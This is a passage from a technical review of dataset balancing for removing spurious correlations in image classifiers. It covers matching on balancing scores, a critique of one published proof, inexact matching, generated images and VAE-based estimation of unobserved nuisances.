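The effective sample size falls quickly as the correlation gets stronger. For two classes with shares p and 1 − p in every stratum, it is a fraction 4p(1−p) of the original size. That is 64% for p = 0.8, 36% for p = 0.9 and only 4% for p = 0.99. For m classes, the fraction is m² divided by the average of Σ_y 1/p(Y=y | b) over the scores in the data. With ten classes, one with share 0.9 and the others equally rare, 1,000 images have an effective size of 123. Choosing a = 4 instead of 9 raises this only to 151, so partial matching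 helps little unless a is very small.

Makar and colleagues also note that weighting leads to high variance. They counter it by adding a penalty to the loss that pushes the network towards an internal representation independent of the nuisance.

### Two forerunners

The idea of filling mini-batches with matched partners comes from research on treatment effects. *Perfect Match* (Schwab, Linhardt and Karlen, 2018) trains a network to predict an individual's outcome under each of several treatments. In the notation used here, the network predicts X from Y and Z, whereas a classifier predicts Y from X. For every individual in a random batch, the algorithm adds one match from each of the other treatments, which corresponds to a = m − 1.

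Their matching rule is looser than that of Wang and colleagues because it finds a match with treatment y by comparing only the probability of y, not the whole vector of probabilities. With three or more treatments, the members of a group may therefore belong to different strata. The complete set of matches is still balanced, because among individuals with the same probability of y, covariates have the same distribution in those who had y and those who didn't. Matches with treatment y can therefore represent everyone who had another treatment, and each treatment ends up with the covariate distribution of the whole population. This argument requires every anchor to have a match for every treatment, so it doesn't directly apply to smaller values of a.

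Schwab and colleagues also tested how much matching is necessary. On simulated data about readers' opinions of news articles viewed on eight kinds of device, the error fell steadily as they raised the share of matched samples in a batch from 0 to 100%, and even shares below 40% reduced it substantially. Applying the same matching routine once to the whole training set, before training, gave larger errors and more variable training than matching afresh for each batch. This is a reason for caution about matching offline to save time, at least if each anchor keeps the same partners throughout training.

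In *Causal bootstrapping*, Little and Badawy (2019) weight examples instead of matching them with partners. For each label y in the new dataset, they draw an example with that label, with probability proportional to 1/p(Y=y | Z). The drawn inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs of class y after full matching. Their standard version keeps the original label frequencies, but they state that any others are equally valid. With uniform labels, resampling by weight and full matching produce the same balanced distribution. In a test on handwritten digits whose brightness was correlated with the label, resampling raised a classifier's accuracy on data without that correlation from 58% to 93%.

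Resampled data contain many copies of the same example. Little and Badawy warn that if a developer resamples before dividing the data into training and test sets, copies of one image can end up in both. A neural network can memorise individual images, so its test score will then be too high. Rare images are the most likely to appear in both sets because they have the most copies. Matching has the same problem. To avoid it, Little and Badawy divide the resampled data so that the two sets have no original example in common.

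## Which conditional distributions stay the same and which must change

A balanced dataset has to resemble the original in some respects and differ from it in others. Because the score is a function of the nuisance, the original distribution factors as

p(X, Y, Z) = p(b) · p(Z | b) · p(Y | b) · p(X | Y, Z)

where b is short for b(Z). Resampling must treat the last three factors as follows:

- It must preserve p(X | Y, Z), the generating mechanism, so that a red image of class 1 looks the same as before.
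- It must preserve p(Z | b), the mix of nuisances in a stratum, within each label.
- It must replace p(Y | b) with the constant 1/m.

The remaining factor, p(b), gives the sizes of the strata. It can take any value, although the matching algorithm happens to keep it.

The distribution has to stay the same within each label, not only across the whole stratum. Suppose the stratum of red images is 60% dark. If some dark images moved to class 1 and as many light ones moved to class 0, the stratum would still be 60% dark, but shade would now help predict the class. Strictly speaking, the mix could also change to, say, 50% dark, as long as it did so in both classes. Matching on the score cannot produce this change, because it ignores shade.

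The three-colour collection shows the effect on other quantities. As before, we assume the shape indicates the right class 75% of the time, whatever the colour.

| Probability | Original | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Shape typical of class 1, in a red image of class 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Dark red, in the red stratum | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Class 1, in the red stratum | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Class 1, among dark red images | 0.80 | 0.50 |
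| Dark red, among images of class 1 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Class 1, for a red image with a shape typical of class 0 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

Resampling preserves the distributions in the first two rows and replaces the one in the third. The other rows follow from these three. The last row is an instance of p(Y | X), the distribution a classifier learns, so balancing must change at least one conditional distribution to be useful.

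A balanced dataset can therefore match the original only if every label already had probability 1/m in every stratum. Otherwise the two distributions differ. If balancing keeps the nuisance frequencies, all factors except p(Y | b) cancel, and their Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(p ‖ pᴮ) = log m − H(Y | Z) = [log m − H(Y)] + I(Y; Z)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty (entropy) of the label, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the nuisance is known. Their difference is the mutual information I(Y; Z), which measures how much knowing the nuisance reduces uncertainty about the label. The term in brackets measures how unequal the classes are. Neither this term nor the mutual information can be negative, so the divergence is zero only if both are zero. For the thousand red and green images, the divergence is 0 + 0.28 = 0.28 bits. With twice as many images of class 0, it is 0.08 + 0.25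 = 0.33 bits.

### A proof that keeps the label probabilities

Qiang and colleagues, who extended the matching method to self-supervised learning (training without human labels), treat p(Y | b) differently in their published proof. In self-supervised learning, the network typically learns to recognise which views, or altered versions such as crops and colour shifts, come from the same image. One view serves as the label Y and the other as the input X, so each image is its own class and a batch of N images is a classification task with N classes. The nuisance Z includes backgrounds and textures.

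Their target is the post-intervention distribution, in which label and nuisance are independent:

pᴾᴵ(X, Y, Z) = p(X | Y, Z) · p(Y) · p(Z)

The term "post-intervention" comes from causal inference, where an intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of what it normally correlates with, as a randomised trial does with a treatment. Every image counts equally, so p(Y) is uniform and the post-intervention distribution is a balanced distribution.

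Their Theorem 4.7 states that if every match is exact, the resulting batch is a sample from this distribution. The proof, in Appendix A.4, runs as follows in the notation used here:

1. For a training example with a given label, the algorithm draws a other labels uniformly, without repeats.
2. Assume that the labels are "perfectly matched" at every match of the balancing score. Then p̂(Y | b) = p(Y | b) in every training environment.
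3. By the definition of a balancing score, p(Y | Z) = p(Y | b) and p̂(Y | Z) = p̂(Y | b). Hence p̂(Y | Z) = p(Y | Z).
4. Therefore the joint distribution of the resampled data is the post-intervention distribution.

The third step follows from the second, but the fourth does not follow from the third. If resampling preserves p(Y | Z), and also preserves p(Z) and the generating mechanism, then

p̂(X, Y, Z) = p(Z) · p(Y | Z) · p(X | Y, Z) = p(X, Y, Z)

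This is the original distribution, with every correlation intact. In the thousand images, class 1 would still make up 80% of the red images and 20% of the green ones. Changing the nuisance frequencies would not remove the dependence. If the collection became 90% red, the two percentages would stay the same, and colour would still predict the class. Label and nuisance are dependent as long as two nuisance values with different label probabilities both occur.

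The proof defines p as the distribution of the training environment and describes the resampled label probabilities as "identical to the original data distribution". This conflicts with reading "perfectly matched" to mean that every label appears equally often at every score, which would make p̂(Y | b) equal to 1/m and the conclusion correct. The uniform p(Y) does not repair the argument, for the same reason that class balancing does not remove a spurious correlation.

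### The only case in which the identity holds

The identity in step 2 also conflicts with the sampling rule in step 1. Drawing other labels uniformly gives the formula for p̂(Y=y | b) from the previous section. To find out when this rule leaves a label's probability unchanged, set p̂ equal to p and solve:

(a+1) · p = a/(m−1) + (m−a−1)/(m−1) · p

(a+1)(m−1) · p = a + (m−a−1) · p

a · m · p = a

p = 1/m

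The solution is the same for every a from 1 to m − 1, and resampling changes every other probability. The identity and the sampling rule are therefore compatible only if the data were balanced before resampling, in which case there is no spurious correlation to remove.

Wang and colleagues give a nearly parallel proof that avoids the problem. They draw labels by the same rule and also use the definition of a balancing score to pass from b to Z, but they first calculate p̂(Y | b) from the rule. With a = m − 1, p̂(Y | b) = 1/m, so p̂(Y | Z) = 1/m, and Y and Z are independent under p̂. The step from b to Z preserves whatever probability it starts with, whether that is the constant 1/m or one that reflects the original correlation.

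Their theorem also covers smaller values of a, where some of the dependence remains, whereas Theorem 4.7 has no condition on a.

Both proofs assume that b is still a balancing score after resampling. This is true if the algorithm chooses partners at random among the exact matches, as in the derivation of the joint distribution in the previous section.

Qiang and colleagues published the paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025. As of December 2026, no correction, later version or public review appears to address this step. They word the result more cautiously on their conference poster. There, they match pairs with "similar or identical scores" to make label and nuisance independent "within each batch", and describe the batches as approximating the post-intervention distribution. The phrase "within each batch" suggests a version of the claim that can be defended.

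### Independence within a single batch

The algorithm that Qiang and colleagues print differs from the one in their proof. The printed version draws one pair of views at random and then adds *a* more pairs, each time choosing the remaining pair with the closest score, without checking the labels.

On a dataset with ordinary labels, this algorithm would satisfy the identity exactly. A red image would get other red images as partners, and on average 80% of them would belong to class 1, as in the original data. Together, the batches would then reproduce the original distribution.

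In self-supervised learning, ignoring the labels does less harm because each image has its own label. The rule in the proof would be hard to follow there, since choosing a label first would also determine the image, leaving no other candidates with that label to search for a matching score.

The printed algorithm fills an entire batch from one stratum if all matches are exact. Such a batch follows the distribution

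p(X, Y, Z | b) = p(Y | b) · p(Z | b) · p(X | Y, Z)

so label and nuisance are independent within it. An informal explanation in Appendix F of the paper makes this argument, except that it writes p(Y) and p(Z) where the distributions within the stratum belong. The difference matters because p(Y | b) and p(Z | b) vary from one batch to the next. Averaging the formula over all strata, weighted by p(b), gives back p(X, Y, Z). Label and nuisance can thus be independent in every batch while the training data as a whole are as correlated as ever.

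Independence within each batch does not stop an ordinary classifier from learning a spurious correlation. Suppose each batch contains either 100 red images, 80 of them in class 1, or 100 green images, 20 of them in class 1. Colour is constant within a batch, so it cannot be used to distinguish the images in that batch. But class 1 means the same thing in every batch, and training fits a single network to all of them, so the network lowers its average loss by predicting class 1 for red and class 0 for green, just as it would on randomly mixed batches.

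Contrastive learning, a widely used form of self-supervised learning, is different because its classes exist only within a batch. For each view, the network has to pick out the other view of the same image from the candidates in the batch. Suppose a batch has eight photographs, four taken on pasture and four in the desert. A network that recognises only the landscape can rule out four candidates, which raises its chance of picking the right one from 1/8 to 1/4. If all eight photographs show pasture, recognising the landscape doesn't rule out any candidates, and the chance stays at 1/8. The network then has to use something else, such as the animal.

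In this example, the identity in the proof can also hold while label and nuisance remain dependent across the whole collection. Suppose that Z records only the type of landscape and that k photographs show pasture. Given pasture, each of these photographs has probability 1/k, and every other photograph has probability zero. Sampling at random within the stratum preserves these probabilities, which are already uniform, as the fixed-point calculation requires, once the classes are limited to the photographs in the stratum. The dependence remains across the whole collection because each photograph still has its own landscape.

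### What the batch argument requires

The argument holds only if the whole batch comes from one stratum, so a batch of 256 pairs requires at least 256 images with equal scores. If a batch combined several matched groups with different scores, as the batches of Wang and colleagues do, the landscape would again help tell the groups apart. Equal scores are also a strict condition here because every image is a class. The score vector therefore has one entry per training image, or about 1.2 million for ImageNet, one of the photograph collections Qiang and colleagues use.

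The same image must not appear in a batch as separate classes, but the printed algorithm excludes only pairs that are already in the batch. If the pool contains several pairs made from one photograph, their scores are likely to be very similar, so the search for the closest score will tend to pick them. The network would then have to treat views of one photograph as different classes. Also checking the source image prevents this.

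The training loss must also compare images within the batch. Contrastive losses do this, but Qiang and colleagues also apply their method to other kinds of model, such as masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. A masked autoencoder's loss for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch, so if every image appears equally often, regrouping the images leaves the average loss unchanged. Independence within a batch therefore gives the model no reason to ignore the background. Qiang and colleagues still report higher accuracy for masked autoencoders, perhaps because the grouping affects training in some other way or because inexact matching changes how often the images appear.

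The hardest requirement to meet is overlap. Two views of a photograph usually share more than a type of landscape. For example, both may show the same patch of grass. If Z records only "pasture", the network can still use the patch to match the views. But if Z records the patch itself, every photograph has its own value of Z and no two have equal scores. Wang and colleagues rule this out for ordinary classification by requiring that the nuisance alone not determine the label, but in self-supervised learning a sufficiently detailed background does determine it. Qiang and colleagues assume that each label has a smooth distribution of nuisance values, so their model can assign similar scores to different images. This provides overlap within the model, but the data still contain no photograph of the same animal on different grass.

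Changing the background between the two views also stops it from identifying the matching view. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) cuts the main object out of each photograph and uses an image generator to paint new backgrounds around it. The network then learns to match two versions that share the object but have different backgrounds. Standard contrastive learning alters a single image, so it does not explicitly teach the network to ignore the background. The generated versions don't require a large stratum of similar photographs, but software must be able to separate the object from its surroundings. This is much easier for a cow in a pasture than for the traces a hospital leaves in an X-ray.

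## Inexact matches and missing combinations

The derivation of the balanced distribution assumed that every anchor has partners with exactly the same score. This is realistic with three colours, but if the nuisance is a shade on a continuous scale, almost every image has a different score. Wang and colleagues consider an exact match unlikely in practice. When there isn't one, their algorithm takes the closest example with the required label, however far away it is.

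### An anchor at 0.8 and a partner at 0.6

Suppose a small environment has ten images, five dark red and five light red. In the population, 80% of dark red images and 60% of light red images belong to class 1, so their balancing scores are 0.8 and 0.6. By chance, all five dark red images are in class 1, which happens about one time in three (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Of the light red images, three are in class 1 and two are in class 0.

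A dark red anchor needs a partner of class 0, and the closest one is light red, with a score of 0.6. If each image serves as an anchor once, the result is:

| | Dark red | Light red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Class 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The classes are equal in size, but class 1 contains all the dark red images and a third of the light red ones. A rule that uses only the shade is right on 15 of the 20 images. In this sample, matching has strengthened the dependence between label and shade, raising their mutual information from 0.24 bits in the original ten images to 0.31 bits.

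These errors tend to go in one direction. Class 1 anchors are most common where the nuisance favours class 1, and class 0 candidates are scarce there, so the closest candidate tends to have a lower score than the anchor. Here the average score is 0.7 in class 1 and 0.6 in class 0, and a classifier can use whatever feature produces the difference.

Statisticians often limit the bias from inexact matches with a caliper, the maximum distance they allow between matched items. *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching when estimating differences in means* cites calculations by Cochran and Rubin for a single continuous covariate. In one of their cases, a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations removed 99% of the bias, and a caliper of 1.0 removed 74%. With a caliper of 0.1 on the score, the five dark red anchors above would drop out, leaving ten light red images, five in each class. This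 set is balanced, but it has no dark red images for training the classifier.

### The trade-off in the number of partners

Increasing *a* brings the label frequencies closer to 1/*m* in theory, but it fills more of the batch with inexact matches. Partners make up *a*/(*a*+1) of a batch, which is half for *a* = 1 and 90% for *a* = 9. Wang and colleagues, who varied *a* in an experiment, describe the choice as a trade-off between match quality and the remaining dependence between label and nuisance.

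Increasing a raises the share of partners in the sample but does not make the average partner a worse match, because the algorithm draws the labels at random. If there are ten classes and one of the nine other labels has no example near the anchor's score, each partner has a one-in-nine chance of being a poor match for that reason, whatever the value of a.

| Partners (a) | Remaining imbalance with exact matches | Share of the batch that is badly matched |
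|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 11% | 8.9% |
| 9 | 0% | 10.0% |

Going from four partners to nine removes the last 11% of the imbalance and adds only about one percentage point of bad matches, so full matching looks like the better choice here. It becomes less favorable when most labels lack a close match, as is likely with hundreds of classes. With 345 classes and a = 344, 344 of every 345 images would be partners.

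### How the error grows with the number of dimensions

The distance to the closest match depends heavily on how many variables are used for matching. Abadie and Imbens (2006) analysed this for medical and economic studies in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*. In the 2004 version, they match each of N individuals on k continuous covariates with the nearest individual who had the other treatment. The distance between the two shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k), because the volume within distance r of a point grows as r^k and has to contain roughly 1/N of the data before it includes a match.

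If the m − 1 free entries of the propensity score behave like separate covariates, so that k = m − 1, a thousand times more data reduces the gap as follows:

| Classes | Numbers to match (k) | Gap shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 32 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 65 | 64 | 1.1 |

The last rows may be too pessimistic. Abadie and Imbens assume that the covariates fill a k-dimensional region, but a score computed from two nuisance features varies in at most two dimensions, however many classes there are. The relevant dimension is the smaller of m − 1 and the number of nuisance features.

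Gaps between partners bias the estimated treatment effect. Abadie and Imbens prove that the average bias is in general no smaller than order N^(−2/k), while random sampling error is of order N^(−1/2). When k is above 4, the bias can therefore shrink more slowly than the sampling error and become the main source of error in a large study.

Jin (2026), in *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?*, shows that inexact pairs can still produce balanced groups, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Earlier proofs added up the distances within pairs regardless of direction, which hides the cancellation. Jin pairs each treated person with a different untreated person to minimise the total squared distance. The result requires continuous covariates with no gaps in their range, and a probability of treatment that varies smoothly with them. At every covariate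 value, this probability must also stay above some minimum and below one half by a fixed margin, so that untreated people are plentiful everywhere.

When the covariates have at most three dimensions, the two groups' averages of any sufficiently smooth function of them differ, in large samples, by less than the sampling error. Jin constructs an example with four dimensions in which the difference is as large as the sampling error, and examples with more dimensions in which it is larger. In simulations, confidence intervals were reliable up to three dimensions, contained the true value too rarely at four, and got worse beyond that.

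Balance for every smooth function is close to what a classifier needs, since a network may pick up any function of the nuisance. But the condition on the treatment probability fails in the data that need balancing. Among the thousand images, class 1 is the majority in red and class 0 in green, so neither class is in the minority for both colours. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues makes up for the shortage by using the same image several times, which Jin's theorem does not cover. However, the remaining dependence only has to be too weak to affect the classifier's predictions, which requires less precision than a confidence interval does.

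### Equal scores without equal nuisances

In the red stratum of the three-colour collection, 60% of each class is dark. Two items drawn at random, one from each class, always have the same score but differ in shade 48% of the time (2 · 0.6 · 0.4). King and Nielsen (2019) based their case against propensity matching on such mismatches in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*.

In a fully blocked experiment, researchers pair people with identical covariates and then randomise the treatment within each pair, so the two groups' covariates match exactly. In a completely randomised experiment, a coin flip decides each person's treatment, so the groups' covariates match only on average. Matching directly on the covariates imitates the first design, while matching on the propensity score imitates the second and ignores any covariate differences that don't change the score.

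King and Nielsen further argue that propensity matching can increase imbalance. Researchers often discard the pairs whose scores differ most. Once the remaining scores are nearly equal, discarding more pairs amounts to discarding people at random, which makes the groups less alike. Suppose two groups are perfectly balanced, with one man and one woman in each. If one person is removed at random from each group, the two who remain are of different sexes half the time.

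The same thing happened in real data. King and Nielsen reanalysed a survey of 3,141 people about civic education in Kenya and a dataset of 2,627 country-years on cuts in foreign aid. As they tightened the caliper, imbalance rose from the first step until no data remained. They found similar patterns in almost all of more than twenty unpublished datasets. In a simulation, they fitted 512 regression models to each matched dataset and reported the largest estimated effect, as a researcher hoping for a large effect might. Tightening the caliper at first reduced the bias of this estimate and then increased it sharply.

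Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, replies that these mismatches are due to chance. The treated person has the higher value in some pairs and the untreated person in others, so the differences average to zero over many pairs. King and Nielsen measured imbalance by the average distance between individuals, which is always positive and so cannot show this cancellation. Wan attributes the rise in imbalance only to the greater chance variation of a smaller sample, and sees no need to keep discarding pairs once the groups are balanced. Wan also objects that choosing the largest of hundreds of estimates is biased with any matching method. *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsen Exact Matching* (2026) defends propensity matching against an alternative that King and Nielsen recommend, matching on coarse categories such as age bands. This alternative leaves differences within each category, and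 their size depends on how coarse the categories are.

King and Nielsen accept the balancing theorem, as does Wan, but they disagree about whether balance on average over many samples is enough for a researcher who has only one. For the red stratum, the typical chance difference in the share of dark images between the classes is 0.69/√n for n independent pairs, or 7 percentage points for 100 pairs and 0.7 points for 10,000. Wan is right that this difference is not a systematic bias, but it can be large in a small matched sample, as King and Nielsen point out.

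Most of the paradox does not apply to a classifier trained on resampled batches. The algorithm does not discard poorly matched pairs, and it draws new partners for every batch, so mismatches tend to cancel out across batches. King and Nielsen also exempt inverse weighting and stratification from their criticism, and full matching has the same average effect as inverse weighting.

However, drawing more batches cannot correct chance differences in the collected images themselves. The red stratum has 100 images of class 0, and 55 or 65 of them could easily have been dark instead of 60. The problem is worse in a stratum with only two or three images of the rarer class. If a fence appears in all of them, the network can learn to predict class 0 from a fence. King and Nielsen's concern about researchers who try many models applies in a similar way to training, which searches a vast number of functions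 for one that fits. Wan's argument that chance differences average out applies to an estimator chosen in advance, so it is less reassuring for such a search.

### Empty cells

A small chance of finding a partner is different from no chance at all. Suppose that the collection has no red images of class 0. Red images then have a score of 1, green ones still have a score of 0.2, and each red anchor gets a green partner because no other images of class 0 exist. If every image serves as an anchor once, the counts change as follows:

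| | Red, before | Green, before | Red, after | Green, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 400 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Class 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 900 |

The classes now have 900 images each, but every red image is still in class 1. Weighting fails too, because the formula divides by zero and there is no image to weight. As before, the shape indicates the right class 75% of the time. The best classifier for the resampled data uses the shape to classify green images and predicts class 1 for every red one. It is 47.5% accurate on the reversed collection, where 400 of the 500 red images belong to class 0. Standard training on the same 900 images would give 20% accuracy, and a classifier that always used the shape would give 75%.

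An alternative is to discard all the red images. The green images can then be balanced exactly, and a network trained on them has to use the shape. Whether it recognises the same shapes in red depends on how well it extrapolates, because its training data contains no red images.

If the green images of class 1 are missing as well, colour determines the class completely. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with photographs that show waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. As with shape and colour in the thousand images, the data don't determine whether the task is to recognise the birds or the backgrounds. Liu and colleagues supply the missing information as a broader category, such as "bird", and use a pretrained vision-language model to direct the classifier towards the part of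 the image that matches it.

Empty cells also occur in standard benchmarks. In MetaShift's training images, cats appear only on beds and sofas, and dogs appear only with benches and bikes. Four of the eight combinations of animal and background are therefore empty, and the background always determines the label.

Overlap can fail in practice even if every combination is possible. Suppose the classes are equally common and Z consists of many independent features, each of which points to the right class 60% of the time. With 20 features, a typical image has 12 that point to its own class and 8 that point to the other, so the odds in favour of its class are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. With 100 features, the split is 60 to 40 and the odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Most datasets would contain no partner for such an image. A more detailed description of the nuisance is less likely to leave something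 out, but it pushes the scores towards 0 and 1.

### Filling cells with generated images

An image generator can produce examples that nobody photographed. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, introduced a method now known as Diffusion Driven Balancing (DDB), which keeps the background and replaces the object:

1. For each class, DDB learns a new "word" that makes the generator draw that class's defining features.
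2. It selects the images that a standard classifier gets right most confidently, since these usually show the common combination, such as a landbird on land.
3. Segmentation software finds the bird, and the generator paints a waterbird in its place.
4. DDB deletes the new image unless the standard classifier has become less sure of the old class and the repainted area contributes enough to the change.
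5. The classifier trains again with the remaining images added.

The new image has its anchor's background but a different label, so the two resemble an exact match on the nuisance itself. Because the background can come from a different class, the method can also create combinations of label and background that are missing from the data. Yazdan Parast and colleagues, for example, swap the dogs and cats in MetaShift.

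However, the new images come from the generator's version of p(X | Y, Z), not from the original generating mechanism. If all images of waterbirds on land are generated, traces of the generator become another nuisance, because on a land background they indicate a waterbird. The deletion step removes failed images but may leave such traces in the others.

In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) do not need to know the nuisance. They group the images of each class by visual similarity and use the groups in place of nuisance values. They adapt a generator to these groups and double the dataset with generated images, adding more from the rare groups. They train a classifier on the combined data, then retrain only its last layer on a small generated set with the same number of images from each group. Worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift, compared with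 73.2%, 44.6% and 64.2% for standard training.

To separate the effect of generating images from the effect of balancing, Luo and colleagues took a network trained in the standard way and retrained its last layer on either real or generated images. Both sets had the same groups and the same number of images per group. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
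|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced real images | 80.8% | 69.0% | 67.9% |
| Generated images | 85.9% | 79.5% | 73.4% |

Generated images did better than real ones on all three datasets. One weakness of this comparison is that the network had already fitted the real images, which came from its training set, but had not seen the generated ones. When Luo and colleagues instead used real validation images balanced by their recorded groups, real images did better on Waterbirds, with 89.7% against at most 88.6% for generated images. Generated images still did better on CelebA, with 82.6% against 62.8%, but the real images were used in a simplified form of last-layer retraining. The original form, which averages over repeated random selections of real images, reaches 88.3% on CelebA.

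Adding generated images can also lower worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, adding a quarter as many generated images as real ones lowered it from 73.2% to 65.9%. Adding half as many left it unchanged, and adding an equal number raised it to 77.5%. When the generator was not adapted and received only the class name, adding an equal number lowered it to 70.5%.

SAGE also adds images to rare combinations but does not create missing ones. It forms its groups within each class, so for MetaShift it generates more cats on beds and sofas but has no group for cats on bikes. Its gain there must come from something else, perhaps the greater variety of images. DDB can create the missing combinations, but it depends on software that can find the object and a generator that can depict the new one accurately. Medical images are harder for generators trained mostly on everyday pictures. On skin lesions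 photographed with distracting hairs and gel bubbles, SAGE reached an AUROC of 57.8%, where guessing gives 50% and the best competing method scored 55.1%.

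## Estimating an unobserved nuisance and its score

When the nuisance is unobserved, Wang and colleagues estimate it from the images, labels and environments, then compute the balancing score from this estimate. Qiang and colleagues do the same in self-supervised learning.

### A variational autoencoder with labels and environments

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent variables, and the decoder turns these numbers back into an image. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a probability distribution over the latent variables instead of single values. Another distribution, the prior, describes which latent values are likely before the image is known. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises encoder distributions that are far from the prior.

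In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the latent variables stand for the nuisance Z, and the model has three parts:

- The decoder p(X | Y, Z) takes the label and the nuisance as inputs. It represents the generating mechanism, so all environments share it.
- The prior p(Z | Y, E=e) is different for each label and environment. It represents the spurious correlation.
- The encoder q(Z | X, Y, E=e) estimates the nuisance of a particular image.

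For each environment, training maximises the average of

E_q[log p(X | Y, Z)] − KL( q(Z | X, Y, E=e) ‖ p(Z | Y, E=e) )

This is a lower bound on the log-probability of the images given their labels, so raising it fits the model to the data. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into the propensity score:

p(Y=y | Z, E=e) = p(Z | Y=y, E=e) · p(Y=y | E=e) / Σ_i p(Z | Y=i, E=e) · p(Y=i | E=e)

The label frequencies come from counting labels. Suppose Z is a single number for redness, normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0. If the classes are equally common, the log odds of class 1 are 2Z, so an image with Z = 0.69 has a score of 0.8 and an image with Z = 0 has a score of 0.5. In an environment with the two means swapped, the first image would have a score of 0.2.

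### When the data determine the latent variables

A VAE can fit the images perfectly and still have the wrong latent variables. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) explains this using a prior that is the same for every image, such as a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions. Rotating the latent variables leaves this normal distribution unchanged, and the decoder can undo the rotation before drawing the image. The rotated model produces exactly the same distribution of images as the original, so no amount of data is enough to tell which model is right.

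They solve this with a prior that depends on an observed variable, such as a time index or a class label. They tested it in simulations with five latent variables and 40 data segments, each with its own prior. The estimates had an average correlation above 95% with the true values, while ordinary VAEs failed on the same data.

Wang and colleagues extend this result by using the label and environment together as the observed variable. Their Theorem 3.3 has four main assumptions:

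- The mechanism is injective. An image is f(Y, Z) plus noise, and f never gives the same image for two different pairs of label and nuisance.
- The noise is additive and independent of Y and Z, and its distribution meets a mild technical condition that normal noise satisfies.
- The prior belongs to an exponential family. Given the label and environment, the n components of Z are independent, and each has a density proportional to Q_i(Z_i) · exp( Σ_j T_ij(Z_i) · λ_ij(y, e) ), with k terms in the sum. The functions Q and T are the same everywhere, and only the coefficients λ change. A normal distribution with fixed variance has k = 1 and T(z) = z. If the variance can change too, k = 2 and the functions are z and z².
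- The data include nk + 1 sufficiently different pairs of label and environment. Subtracting the coefficients of one pair from those of the others must give an invertible matrix with nk rows and columns.

The conclusion is that if two models give the same distribution of images for every label and training environment, their latent variables satisfy

T(Z) = A · T′(Z′) + c

where the primes mark the second model, A is an invertible matrix and c is a vector.

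m classes and |E| training environments give m·|E| pairs, so the theorem requires m·|E| > nk. The two-class Colored MNIST has 2 · 2 = 4 pairs and k = 1, which allows up to 3 latent dimensions. VLCS, a set of photographs from four collections, has five classes and three training environments, so it has 15 pairs, which allow up to 7 latent dimensions with k = 2.

| | Training environments | Classes | Pairs | k | Largest n allowed | n used |
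|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| VLCS | 3 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| OfficeHome | 3 | 65 | 195 | 2 | 97 | 64 |
| DomainNet | 5 | 345 | 1,725 | 2 | 862 | 64 |

Having enough pairs is necessary but not sufficient. If only the distribution of colour changed in Colored MNIST, the coefficients would vary in only one direction, so the matrix would be invertible for n = 1 but not for n = 3.

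### Why the score needs less than the nuisance itself

The matrix A can mix all the latent variables together, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted to know what each of them means. It does not affect the score. Under the exponential-family prior, the log odds of two labels y and y′ are

log [ p(Y=y | Z, E=e) / p(Y=y′ | Z, E=e) ] = Σ_ij T_ij(Z_i) · [ λ_ij(y, e) − λ_ij(y′, e) ] + constant

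The functions Q cancel because they are the same for both labels, so the log odds are a linear function of T(Z). Replacing T(Z) with A · T′(Z′) + c gives a linear function of T′(Z′) with different coefficients but the same value for each image.

The same holds for any invertible change of scale that is the same for all labels. If one model measures redness from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, each density in the second is a hundredth of the corresponding density in the first. The factor cancels in Bayes' rule, which depends only on the ratios of densities.

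The score can be correct even when some information about Z is lost. If the label affects only the variance of a latent variable and not its mean, then T(z) = z², so z and −z have the same score. A model that does not distinguish z from −z would still match images correctly.

### A gap in the identifiability proof

This invariance requires one transformation for all labels, and the published proof does not establish that. It runs as follows:

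1. Remove the noise. The two models then agree on the density of noise-free images for each label and environment.
2. Take the logarithm of this density for a fixed image at each of the nk + 1 pairs, and subtract the equation for one pair from the others. The terms that depend only on the image cancel.
3. Solve the remaining nk linear equations for T.

Step 2 of the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues works because their decoder does not take the observed variable as input, so the same image can occur with any value of that variable. The decoder of Wang and colleagues takes the label as input, and because the mechanism is injective, each noise-free image belongs to only one label. The image's density under any other label is zero, so its log density is undefined there. The subtraction is therefore valid only between environments with the same label, and it gives a separate A and c for each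 label.

The red and green images show what can go wrong. Suppose the latent variable has two values, u and v. The natural model uses u for red and v for green. An alternative model does the same in class 1 but swaps u and v in class 0. Its decoder receives the label, so it can still draw every image correctly.

| | p(u \| class 1) | p(u \| class 0) | Score of u | Score of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
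| Natural model, first collection | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Natural model, reversed collection | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
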